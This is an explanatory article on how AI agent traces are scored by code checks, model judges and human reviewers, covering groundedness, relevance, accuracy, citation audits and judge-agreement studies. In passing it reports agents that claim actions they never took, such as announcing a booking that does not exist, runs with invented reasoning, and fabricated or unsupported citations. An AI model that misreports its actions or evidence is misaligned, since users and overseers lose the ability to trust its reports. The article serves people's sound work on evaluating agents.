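# Scoring agent execution traces with model judges and human reviewers

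## Agent traces and the ways of scoring them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually calls to tools such as a search engine or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which can answer from memory in one step, an agent may take dozens or even hundreds of actions before it replies, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The software around the model records the run in order, from the request through each step to the final answer. Developers call this record a trace or a trajectory.

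Developers score traces to find out whether a recent change made an agent worse, benchmark makers to rank agents, and researchers who train models on past runs to filter out the bad ones. They mostly assess factuality (whether the claims in a trace are true), relevance (whether an answer, a retrieved passage or an action bears on the request) and accuracy (whether the result matches a reference answer or a required end state). Reading every trace by hand takes too long, so much of this work now goes to a model judge, which is a second language model prompted to give a verdict or a score. How reliable its verdicts are depends a good deal on what the trace contains and how much of it the judge is given.

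### What a trace records

The basic unit of a trace is the step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that many later agents follow. At time *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* is an action. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), in practice the language model, picks the next action. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are free text the model can write between actions. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context for later steps. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the agent had only three actions apart from thoughts: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

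A step therefore has up to three parts (reasoning, action and observation), and they are not equally good evidence. The observation comes from outside the model. The reasoning is the agent's own account of what it is doing and can be wrong about what is on the page, so a judge that accepts it without checking is relying on part of what it is supposed to evaluate.

The definition of an observation depends on the agent. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a browser screenshot plus the page's underlying structure and its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. Phone agent traces contain a similar mix of screenshots, interface trees and executed actions, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026).

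Logging software divides the same run differently, into spans. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, defines a span in its *Traces* documentation as one piece of work with a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. All spans in a trace share a trace ID, and every span except the first also carries the ID of a parent, so they form a tree. The root span covers the request from start to finish. Dong, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents*, list the kinds of span that agents produce, including calls to a language model, calls to a tool, and retrievals from a document store. A session groups several traces, such as those for successive requests in one conversation. A single step in a run usually produces two spans, a model span that records the reasoning and the choice of tool, and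 then a tool span that records what the tool did.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, recommend recording token counts but make message text an opt-in field. A team that never opts in can end up with a trace that shows how many tokens each call used but contains nothing a judge could check for truth.

The trace below is invented. Someone has asked an agent how much a city's bus ridership grew from 2022 to 2024.

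| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need ridership figures for both years. | Search for the city's bus ridership, 2022 and 2024 | Two pages: the transit authority's ridership statistics, and an article on the history of the city's trams |
| 2 | The statistics page should have both figures. | Read the statistics page | 40 million trips in 2022, 46 million in 2024 |
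| 3 | 46 is 15% more than 40. | Finish with the answer "15%, because of free fares" | None |

Neither page mentions fares, and the tram article is off topic. The percentage is right, since (46 − 40) / 40 = 0.15, but the explanation in the second half of the answer isn't grounded, meaning that nothing the agent observed or cited supports it. Groundedness differs from factuality. The city may well have abolished fares in 2023, so the explanation could be true even though the agent had no basis for it. A claim can also be grounded but false, as "15%" would have been if the statistics page had contained a typing error.

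### Code, models and people

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts scorers into code-based, model-based and human. A code check compares strings, runs a test suite or queries a database. It is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it rejects valid answers that its writer did not foresee. A check that looks for "15%" passes the ridership answer without testing the fares, and it fails an agent that writes "fifteen percent".

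This brittleness can change scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the grading and task bugs and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Because the setup also changed, the increase can't all be attributed to grading. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct runs that had failed an exact-match check and found that 29% had the right answer, but in words that didn't match the label.

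A model judge can handle rewording and tasks that have no single right answer. But it costs more to run than a code-based check, its verdict can change from one call to the next, and someone has to check it against human verdicts before relying on it. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, but they usually supply the reference labels, the verdicts treated as correct when researchers test a judge. They also tend to have better access to evidence of what the agent did. Lù and colleagues gave their expert reviewers an interface that showed the goal, the agent's reasoning and actions, and a screenshot for each step with the clicked element marked. Where screenshots were not enough, the reviewers could open the web environment itself.

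Any of these scorers can assess the final answer, a single step or the whole trace. Dong and colleagues report this division from existing developer tools. For the ridership run, scoring the final answer means judging only "15%, because of free fares". Scoring a step might mean asking whether the search in step 1 was sensible. Scoring the whole trace means asking whether the agent took sound steps to reach its answer and had a source for each claim.

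The choice matters because an agent can reach a correct answer through a bad trace. Yao and colleagues also read runs with correct answers, and found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of the ReAct runs and 14% of the runs where the model reasoned without tools. Scoring only the answers would give all of these runs full marks.

Anthropic nonetheless advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Its concern is that trace checks requiring certain tool calls in a certain order fail agents that find a valid route nobody planned for. That concern is fair, but it does not apply to checking whether each claim has a source, because the agent can pass that check by finding the source in any way.

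When an agent changes its environment, the state of that environment at the end of the run can also be scored. Anthropic calls this state the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript, its preferred word for the trace. For example, an agent can end a run with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists in the airline's database. Where a code check can query the database, it establishes whether the reservation exists more reliably than any reading of the transcript.

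### From trace to verdict

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a basic model judge as a function, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the item under judgment, *C* is the accompanying context (a rubric, a reference answer, some worked examples) and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge model can use only *x*, *C* and what it learned in training. Building the two inputs and handling the output takes six stages.

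What gets recorded limits how well a run can be scored, because the decisive evidence may be missing from the log. You et al. give workspace files, database records and the state of a screen as examples of what a judge cannot recover from text. If a refund tool returns "OK" and then fails silently, the trace looks the same as that of a successful run.

Traces are often too long or contain too many images to give to a judge whole, so the next step is to select and shorten the material to produce the judge's view, which is what the judge reads. Lù and colleagues compare three designs for web agents. The first, from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, gives the judge the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final state of the browser, as either a screenshot or a caption written by another model. The second, NNetNav, uses a model to summarise the changes between successive pages and gives the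 judge those summaries. The third, Lù and colleagues' own simplified judge, reads the address, action and reasoning for every step, but only the last page.

With that last design, the judge for the ridership trace sees the statistics page and can tell that it does not mention fares. It does not see the tram article, so it cannot rule out that the explanation came from there. If the judge sees only the request and the final answer, it has nothing to check the explanation against. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *trajectory-judge* that if a fault leaves the final answer unchanged, such a judge receives exactly the same input as it would for a clean run. A more capable judge model could not tell the two runs apart either.

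Some teams give the judge the whole trace. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer over hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. For every step, its judge must determine which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step advanced or completed it. After trying many designs, the researchers chose to send the entire trajectory in a single request.

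A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge. Lù and colleagues' judge answers four questions: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, how close to optimal it was on a four-level scale, and whether it looped. Anthropic recommends a separate rubric for each quality and a separate judge call for each rubric. For example, a judge asked only "Is this a good answer?" about the ridership answer has to weigh a correct percentage against an unsupported cause, with no guidance on which counts for more. If it is asked separately whether the arithmetic is correct and whether every claim has a source, it can answer the first with a clear yes and the second with a clear no.

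The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is typical. It contains the instruction and the trajectory, along with directions to be a "neutral and impartial judge", look for errors, and check that the steps follow logically. The judge must explain its analysis before giving a verdict of TRUE or FALSE inside double square brackets. This format gives the judge no way to express uncertainty. Anthropic suggests adding one, such as letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, so that it does not make something up.

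A program then parses the reply, which is why the format is strict. It searches for the fixed string and discards the rest, or stores it as an explanation. Parsing can fail if the judge doesn't follow the format. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested early judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 gave between 1% and 4% of their verdicts in the wrong format, while GPT-4 gave none. The final score depends on whether the program retries such cases, drops them or counts them as failures. It also depends on any cut-off used to turn a rating into pass or fail. NNetNav's judge, for example, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and the program applies a threshold of 4.

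The last stage is aggregation. Within one run, Anthropic describes requiring every check to pass, comparing a weighted total with a threshold, or mixing the two. The ridership answer passes on arithmetic but fails on support, so it fails under the first rule. Under the second, with equal weights, it scores 0.5, and whether it passes depends on the threshold. Agents behave differently each time, so there is also more than one correct way to summarize results across runs. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three independent tries (1 − 0.25³) but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (0.75³). Evaluators usually add the result to the log. OpenSearch's *Agent Evals*, documentation for an open-source monitoring system, defines a "score" as a quality measurement attached to a trace or a span.

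### Where model judging came from

For most of the history of language technology, either people rated outputs, which was slow, or a program compared each output with a reference text to compute a metric such as BLEU (for translation) or ROUGE (for summaries). You et al. note that such metrics need a task with a well-defined target, which open-ended writing lacks.

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of a third option, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge". They had six chatbots answer 80 two-turn questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 voted on the same pairs. In their main result, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

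The famous figure covers only votes where neither side declared a tie. On those votes, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-4 still agreed with humans at least as often as a second human did, so the main conclusion holds. But the voters were choosing which of two chat replies they preferred, so this 2023 result is only weak evidence about judging whether an agent did what it reported.

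### Measuring a judge

The tie problem shows why an agreement figure means little unless we know how much agreement to expect by chance. If experts label 80 of 100 runs as failures, a judge that ignores the trace and always answers "fail" will agree with them 80% of the time.

Better measures use four counts, defined here with success as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a successful run that the judge marks as successful, and a false positive (FP) is a failed run that it marks as successful. A false negative (FN) is a successful run that it marks as failed, and a true negative (TN) is a failed run that it marks as failed. The table compares the always-"fail" judge with a second invented judge, which reads the traces and gets TP = 15, FP = 8, FN = 5 and TN = 72 on the same 100 runs.

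| Measure | Formula | Always "fail" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (TP + TN) / all runs | 80% | 87% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 65% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0 | 0.62 |

Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge labels successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it labels successes. Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Which metric matters most depends on how the judge is used. Lù and colleagues put precision first because researchers use judges to pick runs for training, where every false positive trains the agent to repeat a failure, while a missed success only wastes some data.

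Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. In the formula, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall rates of "success" and "fail" but assigned verdicts at random. For the always-"fail" judge, *p*ₑ = (0 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.8, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. The second judge labels 23% of traces "success", so *p*ₑ = (0.23 × 0.2) + (0.77 × 0.8) ≈ 0.66 and kappa is 0.62. The two judges differ by only seven points in raw agreement, even though the first does not distinguish successes from failures at all.

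In studies where the judge looks for faults, a faulty run is the positive case, so precision and recall describe how well the judge finds faults. The error to watch for is a false alarm, where the judge flags a clean run as faulty.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the agents it scores succeed. If the second judge scored a stronger agent that succeeds on 80 runs out of 100, with the same 75% recall and 10% false-positive rate, it would pass 60 real successes and 2 failures. Its precision would rise from 65% to 97%, while its raw agreement with the experts would fall from 87% to 78%. Published precision figures are therefore hard to compare unless the agents' success rates are also reported.

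## How factuality, relevance and accuracy are calculated

Factuality measures how well part of a trace matches the real world, groundedness how well it matches the agent's own evidence, and accuracy how well it matches a reference answer or end state. The three are easy to confuse because they all measure a match. Relevance is judged only against the request.

Papers and software use other names for these scores. Es, James and colleagues (2023) call groundedness "faithfulness" in *Ragas*, and many later tools do the same. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) includes a "truthfulness" prompt, but its judge compares the generated answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they mean the same thing, so the result is an accuracy score. The most reliable way to tell which score a paper reports is to check what information the judge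 was given.

Agents also make claims about their own actions. When a customer-service agent writes "I have cancelled your order", the evidence is a successful tool call in the trace. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, therefore run two groundedness checks. The first tests whether the data an agent gives the user appeared in an earlier tool response, and the second tests whether the actions it reports match the calls it made.

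### Scoring claim by claim

One verdict on a long answer is too coarse, because long answers usually mix good claims with bad ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in text from ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported pieces. Their method, which gave the paper its name, scores each piece separately. A model splits the text into short claims, a search finds evidence for each claim, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. The score is the supported share:

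*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that source *C* supports) / (all claims in *y*)

What the formula measures depends on the source *C*. Min and colleagues checked whether English Wikipedia, chosen as a source that readers trust, supported each claim, not whether the claim was true in an absolute sense. With a good outside source like that, the formula estimates factuality. If *C* is the set of observations in a trace, the same formula measures groundedness. Ragas uses it that way, with the retrieved passages as the source.

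Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 183 people. Human annotators, at about $4 per biography, found that 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims were supported, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. An automated version estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. This is weak evidence that its individual verdicts were accurate, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score.

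SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024 and used Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, checks that it is relevant, writes and runs search queries, and gives a verdict. The rewriting step matters even more for traces than for chatbot text. In the ridership trace, "46 is 15% more than 40" is only arithmetic unless the claim also says that the numbers are millions of bus trips in 2024 and 2022. Both methods are now mostly of historical interest, and newer verifiers such as *DeepFact* (2026) work on whole research reports.

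FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by saying very little. The benchmark released with SAFE also measures recall, which depends on how many supported facts a reader would want (*K*), and reports the harmonic mean of the two as F1@*K*. In the results that *HalluLens* (2025) summarises, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

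### Choices that change the score

Every step in claim-level scoring involves a choice that can move the result, and two papers that both report "groundedness" may have chosen differently.

The splitter determines which claims count in the denominator, and its mistakes are hard to see. If it drops a false claim, the judge never receives that claim, so the score can miss the error even when every verdict is correct. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, had two law-trained annotators check its verdicts, but they labelled only the claims the tool had extracted. The paper acknowledges that this check could not reveal claims the splitter had dropped.

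Searching for evidence can fail too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic citation check agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases don't cover. Incomplete evidence can also make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges whether cited documents were still in force. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the publisher's record, the judges caught markedly fewer of those outdated citations than when they had only the documents' text, and they usually gave no sign that anything was missing.

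Metrics also differ in what they count as support. The groundedness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) gives half credit for partial support, which Min and colleagues avoided because raters disagree about what "partial" means. It also tells the judge to mark common knowledge as supported even if no retrieved passage contains it. *GRACE* (2026) counts anything that follows logically from the context as faithful to it. That seems right for agents, which often calculate or combine what they find. A judge that accepted only literal matches would reject the 15% growth rate in the ridership answer, because the statistics page gives only the two totals.

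The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same number of supported claims first by the number of claims that carry a citation, then by the total number of claims. On one set of research questions, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 63.6% by the first measure and 28.8% by the second, which implies that somewhat less than half of its claims carried a citation. Neither percentage measures whether the uncited claims were false.

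*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares each cited statement with its source. It checks each uncited statement with two web-connected models, which give three verdicts each, and takes the majority verdict. For OpenAI's Deep Research, 79% of cited statements matched their sources and 96% of uncited statements passed the web check. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools, the figures were 45% and 99%. The same reports can therefore score poorly on groundedness and well on factuality. The two percentages cover different statements, and agents may well leave citations off the ones that are easiest to confirm, so the results don't show that uncited statements are safer.

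Groundedness also becomes ambiguous when several agents work on one report. A typical research system has one agent that searches, another that writes notes and an orchestrator that assembles the report. If the notes misreport a web page, a sentence in the report can match the notes but not the page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) handles this by testing each sentence against the inputs of the agent that wrote it. A judge extracts every passage in those inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If they do, the judge repeats the test twice, first using only the passages that had a citation, then only those whose sources the sentence itself cites.

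In Nvidia's AI-Q system, this method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a correct claim with its source missing. Scoring only the final reports against their sources would have labeled both kinds of error "unsupported", although they need different fixes. The judge's labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences (a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people), so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

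### Relevance

Evaluators usually measure two kinds of relevance. Context relevance is the share of retrieved material that helps answer the request. Answer relevance is how directly the answer addresses the request.

For context relevance, Es and colleagues have a model copy out the sentences that could help answer the question, then divide that count by the total number of sentences retrieved. Other evaluators count whole passages or pages, which gives very different scores for the same search. An agent writes its own search queries, so evaluators must also choose whether to compare the retrieved material with the query or with the user's request. A page can match a badly chosen query perfectly and still be useless for the request, and a judge that sees only the query and the page will give that search full marks.

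Es and colleagues calculate answer relevance backwards. A model reads the answer and generates *n* questions that it could be answering. The program converts each question into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measures the cosine similarity with the user's question *q*:

AR = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *qᵢ*)

Questions generated from an incomplete or padded answer tend to be further from the original. A simpler option is to ask a judge directly whether the answer addresses the request. Neither method checks whether the answer is true, so "Ridership fell by half" is a relevant answer to the ridership question even if it is false.

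Relevance was harder to score than groundedness in Es and colleagues' one comparison with human annotators. On pairs of answers or passages drawn from 50 Wikipedia topics, their metrics agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on groundedness, 78% on answer relevance and 70% on context relevance. The judge was GPT-3.5, an older model that often had difficulty picking out the important sentences from long passages, so these figures are out of date. The groundedness test was also easy, because it compared an answer written from the source page with one written without it.

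### Accuracy

When a question has a definite answer, evaluators measure accuracy by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. When an agent changes something, they compare end states. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, compares the database after the conversation with the database that a correct run should produce. Its successor τ² also checks whether the agent's final message to the customer is correct, according to *Willful Disobedience* (2026).

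It is also possible to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*, the documentation for a widely used set of agent-building tools, offers four ways to do it. Suppose the reference for the ridership task is a search followed by reading the statistics page:

| Mode | Passes if the agent | If the agent also reads the tram article |
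|---|---|---|
| Strict | makes the same calls in the same order | Fails |
| Unordered | makes the same calls in any order | Fails |
| Subset | makes no calls outside the reference | Fails |
| Superset | makes at least the reference calls | Passes |

By default, two calls count as the same only if their arguments are identical. Unless developers loosen that setting, an agent that searched for "annual bus trips 2022 2024" instead of the exact words in the reference would fail in every mode, even if it found the same page. Tool-call matching suits tasks that require a particular sequence, such as looking up a refund policy before authorising a refund. In open-ended research, it fails agents for taking valid but unplanned routes, a problem Anthropic warns about.

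### The ridership trace, scored

The ridership agent searched once, received two pages, read the statistics page and answered "15%, because of free fares". Between them, its last thought and its answer contain four claims:

1. The city had 40 million bus trips in 2022.
2. It had 46 million in 2024.
3. Ridership therefore grew by 15%.
4. Free fares caused the growth.

The statistics page supports claims 1 and 2 directly and claim 3 by arithmetic. Nothing in the trace supports claim 4.

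| Score | Compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The agent's observations | 3 supported claims out of 4 | 0.75 |
| Context relevance | The request | 1 useful page out of 2 | 0.5 |
| Answer relevance | The request | The answer gives the growth figure the user wanted | Relevant |
| Accuracy | The reference answer, "15%" | The growth figures match | 1 |

These numbers depend on the choices described above. If the judge scored only the final answer, it would find two claims and groundedness would be 1/2. If the splitter divided claim 4 into "the city made its buses free" and "this caused the growth", groundedness would be 3/5. Context relevance would probably be far below 0.5 if it were counted by sentence, since the whole tram article is irrelevant and even the statistics page is likely to contain figures for other years. Answer relevance might also be slightly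 lower on the Ragas measure, because the user did not ask for a cause.

Factuality is missing from the table because the trace alone can't determine it. Three different histories of the city are compatible with everything the agent saw:

| What really happened | Factuality | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| The city abolished fares in 2023, and that brought in the extra riders | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Fares never changed | 3/4 | 3/4 |
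| Fares never changed, and the page's 2024 figure is a misprint for 44 million | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In the first case, the free-fares claim is true but ungrounded. In the last, growth was actually 10%, and two grounded claims are false. Groundedness is 3/4 in every case because it depends only on the trace. The judge can therefore calculate it without outside research, but a response can score high and still contain false claims if the agent's sources are wrong.

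Accuracy does not depend on the agent's evidence. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can ignore the material it is given and still answer correctly. An agent that guessed "15%" without opening either page would therefore also score 1.

### Citation checks on research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured relevance and support for the same citations, which shows how much the two can differ. It studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links to their sources.

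Each report is in Markdown, a plain-text format with a fixed syntax for links. An ordinary parser, with no language model involved, extracts the links, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its sources. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also applies it to all the earlier sentences in the passage that have no citation. A program then fetches every cited page and runs three checks:

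- **Link Works** passes if the address returns readable content.
- **Relevant Content** passes if a model judge, given the sentence and up to 5,000 characters of the page, finds that they are on the same topic.
- **Fact Check** passes if a model judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

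Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. All 11 of the frontier models scored above 94% on links and above 80% on relevance, but only 39% to 77% on the fact check. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
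| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The three open-weight models produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. Each model was probably tested on about 30 questions, because every success rate in the study is a multiple of one-thirtieth. For example, a rate of 83.3% is 25 out of 30 and is impossible with 130 questions.

The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. Relevance stayed above 92% at every setting, while fact-check scores fell:

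| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The average drop is 42 percentage points, which Onweller and colleagues attribute to information overload. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the scores at 2 and 150 calls. GPT-5.4's score at two calls (78.6% before rounding) is what 11 passes out of 14 would give, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 92%. Its score fell only nine points between 10 and 100 calls, and the sharp drop at 150 could come from a few bad reports, since citations in the same report tend to fail together. Claude's score declines more steadily, and because both models' scores fall, some real decline is likely.

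### How much of the gap could come from the judge

The name "Fact Check" can mislead, because the check measures only whether one cited page supports a claim. A claim fails if the page doesn't address it or if the verdict is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that over half of its claims were false. Some of the failed claims are surely true, as the free-fares claim may be.

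To produce the whole 46-point gap between GPT-5.4's relevance and fact-check scores, the judge would have to reject roughly half of the claims that the pages support. A competent judge should do much better than that. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on a very similar task with 100 statement–page pairs. That judge agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. Correcting for the same error rates here would lower GPT-5.4's fact-check score slightly, from 47.7% to about 45%.

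Some judges agree less closely with humans. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.62 between its judge and human labels on 100 support checks. If a judge recognised 80% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, a measured support rate of 47.7% would mean a true rate of about 54%. Correcting for this would narrow the gap but leave most of it.

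Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. A review of that size would almost certainly expose a judge that rejected half of all good citations, but it is too small to measure moderate error rates precisely. If reviewers agreed with 45 verdicts out of 50, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), also a citation study, checked its judge on 200 samples for each of five classification tasks, with three annotators per sample, and reported kappas from 0.79 to 0.88.

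The bigger worry is faults in the judge's input, because calibration against human reviewers can't catch them. If the page text is incomplete or paired with the wrong sentence, a reviewer who reads the same material will agree with the judge's wrong verdict.

Truncation could be one reason the results show high relevance scores but low fact-check scores. The paper mentions the 5,000-character limit (around 800 words) only for the relevance check. If the fact check used the same shortened text, any figure past the limit would count as missing, which would lower the score. Relevance would stay high because the opening of a page nearly always makes its topic clear.

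The parser's rule for uncited sentences could have a similar effect. A writer may put a citation at the end of a paragraph to support only the last sentence, but the parser also assigns it to the earlier ones. Those sentences will usually be on the cited page's topic but contain details that the page doesn't. This would lower scores more for models that cite once per paragraph than for models that cite every sentence, so even the ranking of models may partly reflect citation style.

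Finally, the program judges each sentence against one source at a time. Suppose a report states that ridership rose from 40 million to 46 million and cites one page for each year. Each page contains only half the claim, so a strict judge would fail the sentence against both pages, even though together they support it. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by pooling the cited passages before the test. An agent that makes more tool calls has more pages to combine, so this fault could also explain some of the decline with search depth. Onweller and colleagues could measure all three effects by rerunning the fact check with full pages, pooled sources and only the citations the writer attached to each sentence.

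Other audits suggest that the gap is real but its size depends on the method. Du and colleagues found that cited pages supported 78% of the statements in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research and 81% in those from Gemini's. Li and colleagues obtained a similar figure for OpenAI's, 79%, while Chen and colleagues got between 64% and 80% on three sets of questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across systems. None of these audits used the same models as Onweller and colleagues, but each found that a substantial share of citations fail to support their sentences.

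Results for Perplexity's research agent show how much the method can matter. Du and colleagues measured its citation accuracy at 90%, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 97.5% of its statements had no support in its own listed sources. The studies used different questions and were done at different times. They also used different denominators, since citation accuracy excludes statements without a citation. Readers need these details to interpret a published support rate.

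### What a combined score hides

Many dashboards and leaderboards merge several scores into one. With answer relevance counted as 1, the ridership run averages (0.75 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.81. A second agent might answer "15%" with no explanation, after a search in which only one of four pages was useful. Its groundedness is 1 and its context relevance is 0.25, so it also averages 0.81. A developer who sees only the average can't tell whether an agent invents causes or searches poorly. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating systems that retrieve documents, keeps its metrics separate for this reason.

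A combined score may also leave out a measure the reader cares about. The overall report-quality score in DeepResearch Bench is a weighted mix of comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It excludes citation accuracy, which Du and colleagues report separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had similar overall scores, 40.7 and 40.2, but their citation accuracy was 94% and 39% respectively.

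End-state accuracy can also hide failures. Cao and colleagues took runs that τ-bench had marked as successes for three models and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent had followed the company's policy, reported data correctly, done what it told the customer it had done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. They then disqualified every run that failed a check. The share of tasks that a model solved in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models, which is a reason for caution about the new ranking.

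Gates also have a drawback, because they treat every violation as equally serious. In *Willful Disobedience*, 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ² score contained at least one procedural violation. Across all the Claude runs in the study, though, the agent often broke a rule against sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. A gate that includes that rule would reject a correct refund for a formatting slip, just as it would reject a refund the agent issued without checking the policy.

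## Studies comparing judges with expert labels of success

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with trusted labels. Researchers collect traces from several agents, obtain a reference label for each one, run the judge on the same traces, and count the disagreements. Depending on the study, the labels come from experts who read every trace or from a program that inspects the environment after the run, without using anything the agent wrote.

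Researchers have applied this design to agents that use websites, phones and desktop computers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* covers phones, and *OSReward* (2026) covers desktop computers, testing 27 judges on 1,019 traces. The best-known study covers websites.

### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench in April 2025. It contains 1,302 traces from agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) and run on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted shops, forums and similar sites. AssistantBench uses the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office work. Six experts who research web agents labelled the traces for success, side effects and pointless loops. The researchers then tested 12 judges on the 1,106 traces not set aside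 for development. The table shows five of the judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, simplified judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simplified judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, with captions | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, simplified judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
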